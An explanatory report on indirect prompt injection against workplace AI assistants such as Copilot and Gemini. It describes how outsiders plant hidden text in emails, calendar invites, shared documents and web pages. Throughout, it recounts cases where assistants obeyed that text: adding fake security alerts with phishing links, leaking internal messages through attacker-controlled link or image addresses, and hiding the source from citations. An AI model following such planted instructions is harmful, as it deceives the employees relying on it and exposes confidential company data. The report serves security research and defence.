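# Text-only workplace AI assistants as a route for manipulating staff and leaking confidential data

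## What a text-only assistant can read, and what an attacker wants from it

A workplace AI assistant answers employees' questions using the company's mail, files and chats. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google Workspace with Gemini are two widely sold examples. Each combines a search of the data that the employee can already open with a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what text comes next. Companies adopted these assistants quickly. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) puts the number of businesses using Copilot by mid-2024 at more than 10,000.

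A text-only assistant reads company data and writes answers, but it has no tools for taking actions such as sending a message, paying an invoice or deleting a file. Some of what it reads comes from people outside the company, who can write text that changes the assistant's answers. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. Microsoft (2025) counts it among the most widely used techniques in the AI security flaws reported to the company. It also tops the 2025 list of risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

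### From the question to the displayed answer

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise this week's mail about a merger. According to Microsoft, before Copilot sends the request to the model, it searches Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to a customer's mail, files, chats and calendars, for relevant material. Microsoft calls this step grounding; the more general term is retrieval.

The search works by meaning as well as by keyword. An index represents each piece of text as a vector (a list of numbers) and places texts with similar meanings close together, so the search can pick out those nearest to the question. In Microsoft's example, a user wants to find an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also includes related words such as "excited" and "amazed". Similarly, a request about the merger could bring up a message that mentions only an acquisition.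 The index covers the employee's own mailbox and Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files.

Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in employee has permission to open, so a junior analyst's summary will not draw on the board's private folder, provided that the company set the folder's permissions correctly. These permissions do much less to protect against outsiders, because they control who may open a message regardless of who sent it. If a stranger emails the analyst, the analyst has permission to open the message, so Copilot can retrieve it.

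The selected passages then join the model's instructions and the employee's request in the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes an answer. For the merger request, the context might hold two messages from the finance director, one from the company's lawyers, and one from an address that nobody in the company has seen before. The model writes a single summary from all of it. Copilot processes the summary further and returns it to the app where the employee asked the question. The app then renders the answer, turning the model's text into a page with headings, links and sometimes images.

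Assistants now read more than they used to. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and anything the user attaches among Copilot's sources. For holders of the add-on licence, access to work data is on by default. Microsoft also notified administrators that, between January and March 2026, Copilot Chat in Outlook would go from reasoning over one email thread to reasoning over the whole inbox, calendar and meetings. This matters for the merger example because an assistant limited to one thread retrieves a stranger's words only if the stranger wrote in that thread. Once it searches the whole inbox, any message there can end up in the context, whoever sent it.

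### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form and the database runs them. In both, a system follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to process.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the rules that the assistant's developer set. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in material that the assistant will read. Microsoft calls the two a user prompt injection attack (UPIA) and a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Its example of XPIA is a well-meaning user who asks for a summary of an email that a malicious third party wrote. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the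 indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot and their own test applications.

An attack can be as simple as hiding an instruction in a document. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a system that scores job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the system to approve it. The recruiter asks the usual question and gets a score that the candidate has rigged. David C argues that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, although they can prevent SQL injection.

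People often confuse this with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison thinks the confusion is harmful because developers who make it conclude that they risk only an embarrassing screenshot, and stop paying attention. In the indirect form, the user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) points out.

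### What the outsider can and cannot do

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and how the victim behaves. Reddy and Gujral wrote one for EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in 2025, and it suits text-only assistants generally. The attacker is an outsider who can send an employee an email or a document but has no account, cannot query the assistant and has no other insider access. The employee occasionally uses the assistant for normal work, and it can read whatever the employee can read. Reddy and Gujral assume that the outsider's message gets past the company's ordinary mail filters because it contains only text and no malware.

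NIST draws the same distinction in more formal terms. Query access is the ability to ask a model questions. Resource control is the ability to change documents, web pages or other material the model will read. Indirect prompt injection requires only resource control, and anyone who knows an employee's email address has some limited resource control.

The outsider is still in an awkward position to attack from. They write the text in advance, without knowing when the employee will ask a question, how it will be worded or which other passages will be in the context. They also can't see the answer, unless the answer itself carries information out. But the employee does not have to make any mistake that security training would catch. Microsoft stresses that the attack needs no special file format and that a plain text file is enough. Google describes the same situation for Gemini, in which someone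 shares malicious content with a user who then unwittingly refers to it in a request.

The employee may not even have to open the message. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three ways of getting data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot that are zero-click, meaning the victim clicks nothing malicious. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the email sits in the inbox until the employee makes a legitimate request and Copilot retrieves it. Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato AI Labs, which found them, knows of no attacker who used them.

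This threat model excludes dishonest employees and thieves with a stolen password. Both can do a lot of damage through an assistant, but they already have access that the outsider lacks.

### Two harms that need no tools

A text-only assistant can still cause harm, because employees act on what it writes and the app that displays its answers may contact other computers. An attacker can exploit employees' trust in the assistant to mislead them, or use the app's connections to leak data.

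An attacker may want to mislead the employee. An altered summary of the merger mail might leave out the lawyers' objections or give the wrong date for a decision. The employee then makes the mistake, although the assistant has sent and changed nothing. Greshake and colleagues described the model as a layer between users and information that outsiders can easily manipulate. They warned that an attacker could make it summarise emails or documents wrongly, including other people's, or hide particular sources. They expected the danger to be greater when answers were hard to check, for instance with long documents or a foreign language. A false security alert in an email summary misleads the employee in the same way. NIST classes all of these as integrity violations, in which a system produces output that serves the attacker's aims.

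Some ordinary businesses try this. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These prompts arrive when the user clicks a button rather than by email, and Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures give little indication of how many worked. But the prompts were meant only to influence the reader, which didn't require sending confidential data anywhere.

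Data leaks in a different way, when the app renders the model's output. To display an image stored on someone else's server, the employee's browser has to request it from that server, and the request includes the image's address. If injected text makes the model write an address containing confidential data, the request delivers the data to that server. A link can do the same, but only if the employee clicks it. Microsoft lists four known routes for exfiltration, the movement of confidential data to someone with no right to it. Two depend on tools, but the other two, images and links, also work with a text-only assistant. NIST calls this harm privacy compromise.

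A single attack can both manipulate staff and leak data. NIST cites a proof of concept in which injected instructions made a chatbot coax users into giving their names and then pass the names on. NIST also recognises availability attacks, which stop the assistant from being useful. These are a nuisance, but they don't deceive anyone or leak data.

Vendors treat manipulation and data leaks differently. Microsoft argues that any text given to a model is meant to influence its output, so influence alone cannot count as a flaw. It calls something a vulnerability when it has a security impact, and gives exfiltration and unintended actions as examples. This is reasonable, since an assistant that accurately reports a lie in an outsider's email as the sender's claim has done its job. The problem begins when the email changes how the assistant treats everyone else's messages, or when the assistant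 states the lie as fact, though it is hard to say exactly where that point is. Leaks are much easier to define, which probably skews the public record of AI flaws towards them, regardless of which harm is greater.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known account of when a leak becomes possible. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak data. An attacker can trick a system that has all three into fetching private data and handing it over, but this theft fails if any one of them is missing.

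Willison wrote the warning for people who use AI agents with tools, but he counts loading an image or offering a clickable link as outside communication. A text-only assistant can therefore meet all three conditions. In the merger example, the finance director's messages are the private data and the stranger's email is the untrusted content. The app allows outside communication if it will load an image from, or link to, an address the stranger controls.

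Companies buy these assistants to work with private data, and a mail assistant that ignored all outside mail would be of little use, so the easiest part of the attack to remove is the route by which data leaves. Willison lists fourteen cases of this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, in products that include Slack, Google Bard and Microsoft Copilot. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by closing that route.

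That fix does not stop an employee from being misled. To mislead someone, an outsider needs untrusted content in the context and a person who will believe the answer. Private data may make a false answer more convincing by surrounding it with true details, but the attack does not require private data, or any way to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, restricts the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* welcomes it for targeting the right part of the trifecta with controls that a model cannot override. Yet OpenAI warns, in a description Willison quotes, that an injection in a file or web page could still affect the accuracy of a response, so an employee could still read a false account of the merger even if no data can leave the company.

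### Where acting agents begin

NIST defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, uses the output to choose and run functions, and feeds the results back into the next prompt. An attacker who injects instructions into an agent can cause the harmful act directly, without persuading an employee. According to David C, the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Assistants that send mail, run code or operate other software therefore pose a separate problem, with more possible harms and different defences.

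The boundary between text-only assistants and those that can act used to fall between products, but it now depends on the function in use. In 2025 Microsoft could cite as a safeguard that Copilot in Outlook wrote drafts but the user had to approve and send them. In March 2026, *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) announced that users could draft, edit and send an email without leaving Copilot Chat, and that Copilot could accept or decline meeting invitations under a user's standing instructions. According to a later Microsoft notice, sending from the chat would be on by default for licensed desktop users from early May. A request to summarise the merger mail is still text-only, even when the same window has a send button. The ReLeak attacks fall on both sides of the boundary, since one took data out through an image address when the answer was displayed, while another used code.

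## How an outsider's text comes to steer the answer

Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023. It works against a text-only assistant only if the outsider's text reaches a place the assistant searches, matches something the employee later asks, and changes what the model writes. The attacker also benefits if the employee can't see where the change came from.

### Delivery

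Email is the easiest way for an outsider's text to reach an assistant, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send a message. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in 2025, worked with an email from any sender. The employee did not have to open it, because Copilot searched the mailbox directly. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented it (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

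Calendar invitations also come from outside, but whether they reach the calendar depends on the recipient's settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put hostile text in the titles of invitations to their own Google accounts. The text took effect when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. They saw arguments for classing this as a one-click or a zero-click attack, and settled on half a click. They suspect that most people keep the default setting. Google warns users that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. Someone who has already corresponded with the victim may get past that option. Google added several defences before the paper was published,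 including stricter handling of links.

A shared document can reach many more people than an email. GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that Google has since fixed, let an attacker share a document about budgets without anyone being notified. The security company Noma, quoted by SecurityWeek, explained that the assistant would retrieve the document when any employee later searched for the company's budgets. Emails and calendar events worked too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar problem in company knowledge bases that take in support tickets or product reviews. Support tickets are harder for a company to refuse than documents shared from outside. One hostile document in such a knowledge base can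 affect every user whose question retrieves it.

Anyone can publish a web page, and its text can reach a workplace assistant when the assistant searches the web or when an employee opens the page and asks about it. Greshake and colleagues tested the second case with the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. An attacker may not even need a website, because visitors write the content on social sites. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such sites. It covers the whole path from ingestion to answer, because hostile text is useful to an attacker only if it survives the processing that a system applies to a page before indexing it. The web is probably the weakest of these routes for reaching a particular employee, since the page has to compete with every other page on the subject. An attacker can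 also send a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in, but the employee has to click it.

### Retrieval

The delivered text has no effect until the search selects it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier studies skipped this step by assuming the hostile text was already in the context.

In their set-up, the search compares the question's vector with each passage's by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). The five closest passages go into the context, so an outsider's text *m* gets in only if sim(*q*, *m*) > sim(*q*, *d*₅), where *q* is the question and *d*₅ is the fifth-closest genuine passage.

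Chang and colleagues added one hostile passage at a time to 11 public collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and tried 100 questions on each. The search never selected a passage that contained only the attacker's instructions. Once they tailored the passage to the question, the search selected it almost every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the harder ones. Collection size made no visible difference, but competition from genuine passages did. In the largest collection, the fifth-closest genuine passage had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed.

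Both results are extremes. The untailored passage was on a subject no one would ask about, and a real attacker would at least pick a relevant one. To tailor a passage, the attacker had to know the question in advance and have access to the model that computes the vectors. A passage tailored for one such model could do badly on another, succeeding only 10% of the time in one pairing. Ravia notes that the details of Copilot's retrieval engine are not public.

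EchoLeak falls in between. SC Media reports that in Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email. Ravia explains that if a message occupies a single point in the space of vectors, only questions close to that point will retrieve it. Aim Labs did get Copilot to retrieve its email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often this worked. The victim still had to ask about something the email covered, which qualifies Ravia's claim that the attack did not rely on any specific behaviour by the victim.

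An attacker's job is much easier when the assistant can read outside mail. The sender chooses the subject, and can often guess what the recipient is working on from a job title or a press release. If the assistant selects messages by date, the outsider's message only has to be recent and need not match the request in meaning. Chang and colleagues criticise tests in which the hostile text is in the latest email and the user asks about the latest email. Their criticism is fair for a search over millions of documents, but people do ask for summaries of their recent mail, which Reddy and Gujral give as an example of normal Copilot use.

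The number of genuine messages that match a question probably matters in a mailbox too. A question about the merger would match many, which might crowd out the stranger's message. That is much less likely with a question about a supplier who has written only twice.

### One stream of text

The model receives the whole context as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts each new token from everything before it. David C attributes the missing boundary between instructions and data to the fact that the model only predicts the next token. A sentence in the stranger's email can therefore affect the answer in much the same way as a sentence in the employee's request. The employee usually wants the email to affect the answer, because a useful summary depends on what the email says.

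Checking what the user types doesn't stop these attacks, because the user has typed nothing wrong. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but let similar text through when it came from a web page. Vendors have since added classifiers that look for hostile text in retrieved material, but the EchoLeak attack got past this kind of check.

Chang and colleagues tested what happens next without giving the model any tools. Their hostile passage told the model to give the same one-word answer to every question. Once the passage was in the context, most of the 11 models did so on nearly every collection. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable. The models were all fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an employee would soon notice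 getting the same one-word answer to every question. Still, the result is direct evidence that a single retrieved passage can override the user's question when the model can only write text.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Much of the comparison with SQL injection is accurate. A vulnerable website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, and AI applications build their prompts the same way. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces both attacks to the failure to keep the application's own text separate from outside input.

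The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the visitor's name and passes the name separately. The database then treats the name as a value and never runs it as a command, whatever it contains.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped that language models could take instructions in one parameter and named blocks of data in others, much as databases do. One GPT-3 model already accepted instructions and input separately, but injected text in the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that this fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the time. Separate parameters achieve little if the model then processes their contents together. An assistant also can't treat an email as an inert value, the way a database treats a name, because it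 has to interpret the email to summarise it.

Even a very good filter gives weaker protection than a parameterised query. Willison (2025) points out that parameterised queries protect completely against SQL injection, and so does not accept "no security is perfect" as a defence of a fix that works 99% of the time. Brodt and colleagues add that the outcome of prompt injection, unlike that of SQL injection, is not deterministic. The same hostile email might fail once and work the next time, so a failed attack in testing does not prove that an assistant is safe.

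David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. In the merger example, the assistant can read the finance director's mail, which the stranger cannot access. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". David C advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and not to use a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

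### How a model infers who is speaking

Vendors do have a rough equivalent of the placeholder. Their software adds role tags that label each part of the context as system instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning, its answers, or output from a tool such as a web search. The model is supposed to give each role a different degree of authority, and to use tool output as information but never obey it. Because the vendor's software adds these tags, they look like the dependable marker that David C says is missing.

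Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the tags have surprisingly little effect. The models they examined mostly infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, so text that sounds like the user gets the user's authority even when it is tagged as tool output. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

To measure this, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing each token) and estimate which role the model has assigned to the token. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained the probes to identify the tag. Because only the tag varied, the probes could learn only from differences the tag caused. "Userness" is the probe's estimate of the probability that a token belongs to the user, P(user | *h*), where *h* is the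 model's activation at that token.

Ye and colleagues next took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models they tested, whereas it should have fallen to around zero if the tags determined the role. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. They got a similar result from a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with no tags and 85% when the tags attributed the entire conversation to the user.

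Role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an AI agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command the same but varying how they presented it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The relationship remained when they controlled for the most obvious difference in presentation, but other explanations are still possible.

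Models resist some injections. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models followed ordinary injected commands at most 2% of the time, but a new kind of attack succeeded 56% to 70% of the time across the models. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised what known attacks look like and had not learned to recognise where text comes from. If so, each new kind of attack will need its own fix.

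The success rates from this work don't apply to text-only assistants, because the agents could run commands on a computer. The probe results are more relevant because they concern how a model processes text before it acts, and a mail assistant also processes text. However, they come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models might behave differently. Ye and colleagues also did not test whether higher Userness makes a model more likely to write a misleading summary.

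An attacker may well find it easier to make a model write a misleading summary than upload a file. Brodt and colleagues point out that an attacker has to overcome a model's safety training only when the model would normally refuse the request. A request to leave a paragraph out of a summary does not look suspicious the way a request to upload a private file does. Ye and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic product page could make a model more enthusiastic and tilt its recommendation, even if the page contains no commands. They present this as an idea for future research, but it could matter more than file theft for a text-only assistant.

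### Concealment

An employee sees a document as an app displays it, but the assistant may receive text extracted from the underlying file, including parts that are not visible on the page. Looking over a document before asking about it is therefore a weak safeguard. OWASP guidance, summarised in TechInformed's *Microsoft publishes prompt abuse playbook for enterprise AI*, warns that an injection can work without being visible to people, as long as the model parses it. Greshake and colleagues confirmed this with Bing Chat, using web pages that contained instructions no visitor could see. Brodt and colleagues add that images and audio can also carry instructions if the model accepts those formats.

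The answer's references may also omit the outsider's text. Ravia lists Copilot's references among the safeguards that EchoLeak defeated, because the email could keep Copilot from citing it. This probably worked because Copilot relied on the model to name its sources, and text that steers what the model writes can also steer which sources it names. A list that the search software compiled without the model would be harder to tamper with. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed only what looked like a broken link or image.

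### What became of the 2023 predictions

Greshake and colleagues could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access to it, but they listed the harms they expected as companies connected language models to more data. Researchers have since demonstrated several of these harms in commercial products. The clearest example is data theft through an assistant that reads email, which EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ReLeak all achieved.

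They also predicted that assistants would pass on fraudulent links, and that users might trust these links more than those in a phishing email. Nassi and colleagues made Gemini recommend a crowdfunding project and link to it. They argue that a link to a phishing site would have worked just as well, but they demonstrated only the harmless version.

Another prediction was that an injection could persist in an assistant's memory and affect later conversations. Greshake and colleagues simulated this in a mock application. Real companies attempted it with the prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Those prompts also fit a prediction that assistants would carry advertising that users would not recognise as such.

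Attackers could alter answers from the start. Greshake and colleagues instructed Bing Chat to avoid *The New York Times*. When they asked for US headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary, and when they asked about the newspaper itself, Bing Chat replied that it was known for spreading misinformation. Nassi and colleagues later altered an answer in a widely used product by making Google Assistant read out abuse to a user who had asked about meetings, though the change was obvious. The email worm that Greshake and colleagues built forwards itself to the user's contacts, so it needs an assistant that can send mail.

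Their paper gives no success rates. They reported that their injections often worked on the first attempt, but that the model sometimes lied or asked for personal information too blatantly to be believable. They left it to future user studies to measure how often people would fall for more convincing attempts.

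## How an altered answer misleads the person reading it

After an outsider's text has changed an answer, the attack still depends on the person who reads it. In most published demonstrations, the altered answer contains a false security alert meant to make the employee act immediately. An outsider can also try to change the answer without the employee noticing, such as by removing an objection or planting a recommendation. Researchers have documented the false alerts much better than the unnoticed changes.

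### Trust transfer

Suppose a purchasing manager receives a long email from a company that wants to become a supplier, and asks the assistant to summarize it. The summary gives the prices and delivery times correctly, followed by a notice that someone has signed in to the manager's account from an unknown device and a link for securing the account. The manager follows the link and types a password into a page that the email's sender controls.

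*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes the main risk here as trust transfer, in which readers trust an outsider's words because they trust the assistant that repeats them.

When the email arrives, the manager has little reason to trust it, because the sender is a stranger and security training warns against links in strangers' mail. But the hostile text may be invisible, so the manager sees nothing suspicious in the message. When the manager then asks for a summary, the altered answer may seem more trustworthy than a phishing email, which usually arrives uninvited, because the manager requested it from a tool the employer provides.

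The app displays the outsider's notice in the same panel and tone as the accurate part of the summary. According to Permiso, people have learned to trust system-generated text more than the raw text of an email. The notice also seems to have a plausible source, since a warning about a Microsoft account has appeared inside a Microsoft product. Its wording is urgent, and it gives the manager one obvious link to click.

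A good summary of a phishing email would show that the sender warns of a break-in and wants the reader to click a link, and most employees would be suspicious. The altered summary omits the sender, so the warning seems to come from the assistant itself. Permiso calls this "model-mediated phishing".

Readers may not fall for an altered answer. An account notice is out of place in a summary of a supplier's email, and Permiso concedes that people have been ignoring scary warnings in emails for decades. The demonstrations below did not test altered answers on unsuspecting employees, so they don't show how many would comply. Measuring that would take experiments on persuasion.

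### Permiso's tests of Copilot

Permiso compared three places where an employee can ask Copilot to summarise an email: the Summarize button at the top of a message in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat app. The researchers added text to an email telling Copilot to include their own message in its summary, then asked for a summary as any employee might.

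Their first attempt was crude and asked for a harmless sentence. Copilot detected it and refused to summarise the email. When Permiso used emails with more ordinary business content, the three versions of Copilot behaved differently:

- The Summarize button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes one that contained fragments of the injected text.
- The chat pane was more cautious. It mostly ignored the injected text or refused to follow it, but it complied in some instances, depending on which email program the researchers used.
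- Copilot in Teams complied most readily, producing a normal summary with the attacker's message at the end.

Permiso says that the three versions of Copilot behave like different products with different guardrails, although employees think of them as one. It expects people to drift towards whichever version gives them an answer. If so, an employee's safety depends on the version with the weakest guardrails, because someone who gets a refusal in Outlook can try the same email in Teams.

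The researchers then replaced the harmless sentence with a false security alert. Copilot wrote an ordinary, businesslike summary, followed by a warning about a sign-in from an unrecognised device and a link for securing the account. Permiso points out that the same words at the bottom of the email itself would have made a reader suspicious.

Permiso asked Copilot only to summarise an email, but Copilot followed the injected text and wrote that it would look up the last two Teams messages with a particular colleague. In some cases it then put recent internal content in a link supplied by the attacker and displayed the link in the summary. Clicking the link could send that content to the attacker's server. The false alert therefore both deceives the employee and prompts the click that the leak requires.

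Permiso observed internal content in the link during testing, but says it confirmed the full path, including the employee's click, "conceptually". It adds that a real theft would depend on what Copilot could retrieve, how the app displayed links, which security controls the company used and what the employee had permission to open.

Permiso gives no success rates for these demonstrations. It does not report how many emails it tried or how often it repeated each test, and terms such as "sometimes" and "in most cases" could cover a wide range of rates. Because the same email can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, a small number of trials could have put the three versions in the wrong order. The conclusion that the attack was possible is much safer, since Microsoft reproduced it.

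### Microsoft's fix

Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft acknowledged the report on 26 January and went through further test cases with the researchers on a call the next day. On 28 January it confirmed it had reproduced the behaviour, which it classed as a cross-prompt injection attack. Over the following two days it found that the way certain apps rendered answers and handled links had contributed to the problem.

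Microsoft confirmed on 17 February that fixes had begun rolling out. On 11 March, 47 days after the report, it confirmed that they had reached all the affected products. It published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 on 12 March, the same day Permiso published its findings.

The contributing factors suggest that Microsoft changed at least part of what an answer could display, rather than only making the model harder to steer. Such a change would stop a link from carrying data, but it would do less against a false alert that contained no link. Permiso does not report testing that kind of alert after the fix.

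Some of the fixes also depended on customers. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory in a public database of flaws, lists 20 affected apps, all for mobile devices except Outlook for Mac. It tells customers they need to act and gives the fixed version of each app. An employee with an old version on their phone may therefore have remained exposed after 11 March.

Microsoft titled the flaw "information disclosure", although it lets an attacker show the user a false security alert. According to the advisory, a malicious email could make Copilot present convincing phishing messages, and clicking their links could leak data or open a malicious site. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a CVSS severity of 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity.

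Most of that severity comes from the data that could leak. CVSS has no separate measure for the harm of misleading a reader, so a flaw that only misled people would score much lower, however serious their mistakes. This fits Microsoft's position that influencing a model's output is not a vulnerability until it has a security impact.

### False alerts in Gemini

Researchers had produced similar alerts in Google's assistant well before Permiso's study. Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, sent a malicious email to their own account and asked Gemini about it. Gemini warned them that someone had compromised their password and directed them to a lookalike web address to change it, instead of describing the email.

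Martin and Yeung, who worked at the security company HiddenLayer, reported this to Google. Google declined to track it as a security issue and marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

They also tested Gemini in two other Google products. In Slides, text in a presentation's speaker notes made Gemini replace its summary with a poem built around a 1980s pop song. Gemini produced the summary automatically, so the user did not need to request it. Google replied that it already knew of the issue and also considered this intended behaviour.

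In Drive, Google's file storage service, hostile text in one document replaced the summary of a different one. Martin and Yeung also got hostile text into Gemini's answer through a document shared from another account. The results were silly, but the Drive test is more worrying for a company than the false password warning, because an employee can ask about a trustworthy document and get an answer altered by an untrustworthy one.

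The false alert reappeared in July 2025. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, described a finding that a researcher had submitted to 0din, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems. When the victim used Gemini to summarise an email in Gmail, a warning appeared under the summary, seemingly from Google, that the victim's password was no longer safe, along with a phone number to call.

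The instructions were invisible in the displayed email, which contained no link or attachment for a mail filter to inspect. 0din rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk, but each victim would still have to act. A reporter repeated the test and got Gemini to include a phishing link in the alert, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*.

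Google no longer called this intended behaviour. Tom's Guide reports that Google told the news site BleepingComputer it was introducing further defences and had no evidence of real attacks using the method. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links.

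Blocking links would stop the reporter's version of the attack, but the original used only a phone number. Figueroa recommended checking Gemini's output for phone numbers and urgent security language as well. He also suggested visually separating the assistant's own text from material taken from a source, which would help readers see where a false alert came from.

### The calendar phishing case

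Nassi and colleagues made Gemini recommend a crowdfunding link, and *Invitation Is All You Need!* extrapolates from that to phishing. They accept that users should know not to enter passwords or card numbers on an untrusted site, but think people trust Google's assistant more than they trust emails or text messages.

They also estimated each attack's risk by combining its impact and likelihood. Likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. Most of their attacks scored 2 for user interaction because the victim only had to do something routine, like asking about upcoming events. Phishing scored 0 because the victim also had to hand over their details, and this score lowered its likelihood rating from "very likely" to "likely".

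Nassi and colleagues rated the impact on privacy as critical and the overall risk as very high. They expected their proposed defences to reduce the risk to medium, but they based this on their judgement of how hard the attack would become and did not test it. They were also thinking of private individuals when they put the financial damage from phishing at under $1,000, partly because many countries require a PIN for larger card payments. A stolen work password could cost an employer far more.

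Google's reply described the paper's scenarios as theoretical. That is fair for phishing, but not for the attacks that Nassi and colleagues had recorded on video. Google also said it had rerun the original prompts and many variations to check that its new defences worked.

### False alerts from web pages

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* (May 2026) extended the false alert from email to web pages. A tester opened a page in the Firefox browser and used the browser's option to summarise it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT summarised the page correctly, then added a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link. Permiso got the same result with a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and with an ordinary-looking web page it had built.

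Permiso stresses that the fault lay in how ChatGPT displayed its answers, not in Firefox. ChatGPT presented the page's links and images as part of its own reply, without labelling their source. In one version, the notice contained a QR code for the user to scan. ChatGPT also loaded the images automatically, which can itself reveal information to an outsider.

A company has several chances to stop a hostile email before an employee reads it, but an employee can reach a hostile web page just by browsing. However, the attacker needs the right person to visit the page and ask the assistant for a summary. Web pages are therefore better suited to deceiving whoever happens to visit than to targeting a particular purchasing manager.

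In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher whom Microsoft credited with finding the Copilot flaw, described this as fundamentally a trust boundary problem rather than a model problem. Labelling outside content would help, but the model is still part of the problem, because there would have been no false alert to label if it had ignored the page's instructions.

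OpenAI responded less readily than Microsoft had. It marked Permiso's first report, sent on 29 April, as not reproducible because the report lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which OpenAI first classified as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline ends with publication on 29 May and does not include a fix. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication.

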